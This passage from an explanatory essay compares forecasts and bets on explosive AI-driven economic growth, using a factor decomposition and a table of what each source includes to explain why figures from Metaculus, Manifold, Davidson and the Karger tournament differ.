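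A later deadline has a similar effect. On Manifold's markets, which differ only in their deadlines, the price is about 25% for "before 2035" and 45% for "before 2043".

Two forecasts can differ only because one of them is conditional. The forecast on Barnett's Metaculus question is a 58% chance of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. If such growth could only follow human-level AI, a forecaster who accepted the 58% would reach 34% by 2043 by giving the AI a 59% chance of arriving early enough, and 15% by giving it a 26% chance. The 58% is therefore consistent with both of the other Metaculus forecasts.

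Region matters most for the bet between MacAskill and Moll. The United States produces roughly 26% of world output at market exchange rates, according to Gallup's *The Coming $100 Trillion*. If American output grows by 15% and everyone else's grows by 3%, world growth is:

0.26 × 15% + 0.74 × 3% = 6.1%

MacAskill's side could therefore win *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* in a year when world growth is far below the threshold of every world question in the table. For world growth to reach 15%, the tournament's threshold, the United States would have to grow by 49%. If the United States grew by 15%, the rest of the world would have to grow by 35% for world growth to reach 30%. Conversely, a world boom in 2038 would come too late for MacAskill's side to win but early enough for a "yes" on Manifold.

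### Which factors does each forecast include?

The probability that a growth question resolves "yes" can be written as:

P(yes) = P(AI in time) × P(growth follows) × P(statistics record it) + P(another cause without AI-driven growth)

Each factor in the product is a probability conditional on the earlier events having happened. The last term covers growth from other causes in cases where AI hasn't already produced a "yes".

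| Source | AI in time | Growth follows | Statistics record it | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Estimates | Assumes by definition | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Roodman | Leaves out | Extrapolates growth from past output | Leaves out | Doesn't separate causes |
| Davidson, 2021 | Takes from AI forecasts | Estimates | Leaves out | Estimates at about 1 point, outside the "at least 10%" |
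| Erdil and Besiroglu | Assumes | Estimate | Count as one of nine objections | Leave out |
| Metaculus, after human-level AI | Assumes | Included in the total | Included in the total | Included in the total |
| Manifold, the tournament and Metaculus' other questions | Included in the total | Included in the total | Included in the total | Included in the total |
| Karnofsky and Caplan's bet | Included in the odds | Included in the odds | Not needed, as official figures don't decide | Included, along with a collapse |
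| Karger and colleagues | Assume rapid progress | Ask for a growth rate, not a probability | Included in the rate | Included in the rate |

Using Davidson's central estimates, the product of the first two factors is 27% (0.45 × 0.60). Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 10–33% chance that faulty statistics would hide explosive growth. If they are right, the probability of recorded explosive growth falls to between 18% and 24%, and other causes add about one percentage point. Davidson's figure is therefore somewhat too high for a question that resolves on published data, even for someone who agrees with him about AI and the economy.

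The larger disagreements are about the first two factors. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance and experts gave it 25%. Dividing their answers on transformative AI by these figures gives a rough chance that fast growth follows AGI by 2070, which is 29% for the superforecasters and 64% for the experts. The experts' figure is about double the superforecasters' in both cases. The 64% is uncertain, because using the experts' 10% for the jump in GDP by 2100 instead would lower it to 40%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economic effects of capable AI mattered more than disagreement about AI progress.

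### Can 3.5% and "at least 10%" both be right?

The economists' 3.5% and Davidson's "at least 10%" can't be compared directly, because the first is a growth rate and the second is a probability. The economists' figure is their median forecast for average American growth from 2045 to 2049 after rapid AI progress. Davidson's is a lower limit on the chance of 30% world growth at any time before 2100, whenever the AI arrives.

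A hypothetical economist could hold both views. If AI progress is rapid, she expects American growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, with a 10% chance that it exceeds 7%, the economists' median 90th percentile. She also gives explosive world growth a 1% chance before 2050 and a 9% chance in the following half-century. The total of 10% by 2100 is consistent with her forecast for the 2040s.

Five-year averages also hide short booms. If growth is 31% in one year and 3% in each of the other four, the average is only 8.1% a year. An average of 7% could include a year of almost 25% growth, again with 3% in the other four.

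Still, the economists and Davidson probably do disagree. Davidson's central estimate is about a 60% chance that explosive growth follows sufficiently advanced AI, allowing the economy roughly 20 years to respond. The economists give only about a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s, 15 to 19 years after the rapid scenario.

Wording could again explain part of this gap. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks rather than all, and Karger and colleagues told participants that regulation or social norms might delay its use. A few tasks that only people can do might be enough to keep growth ordinary. To find out how much disagreement remains, both sides would have to forecast the same event, such as the American economy growing 30% in a single year within 20 years of AI that can do every job.
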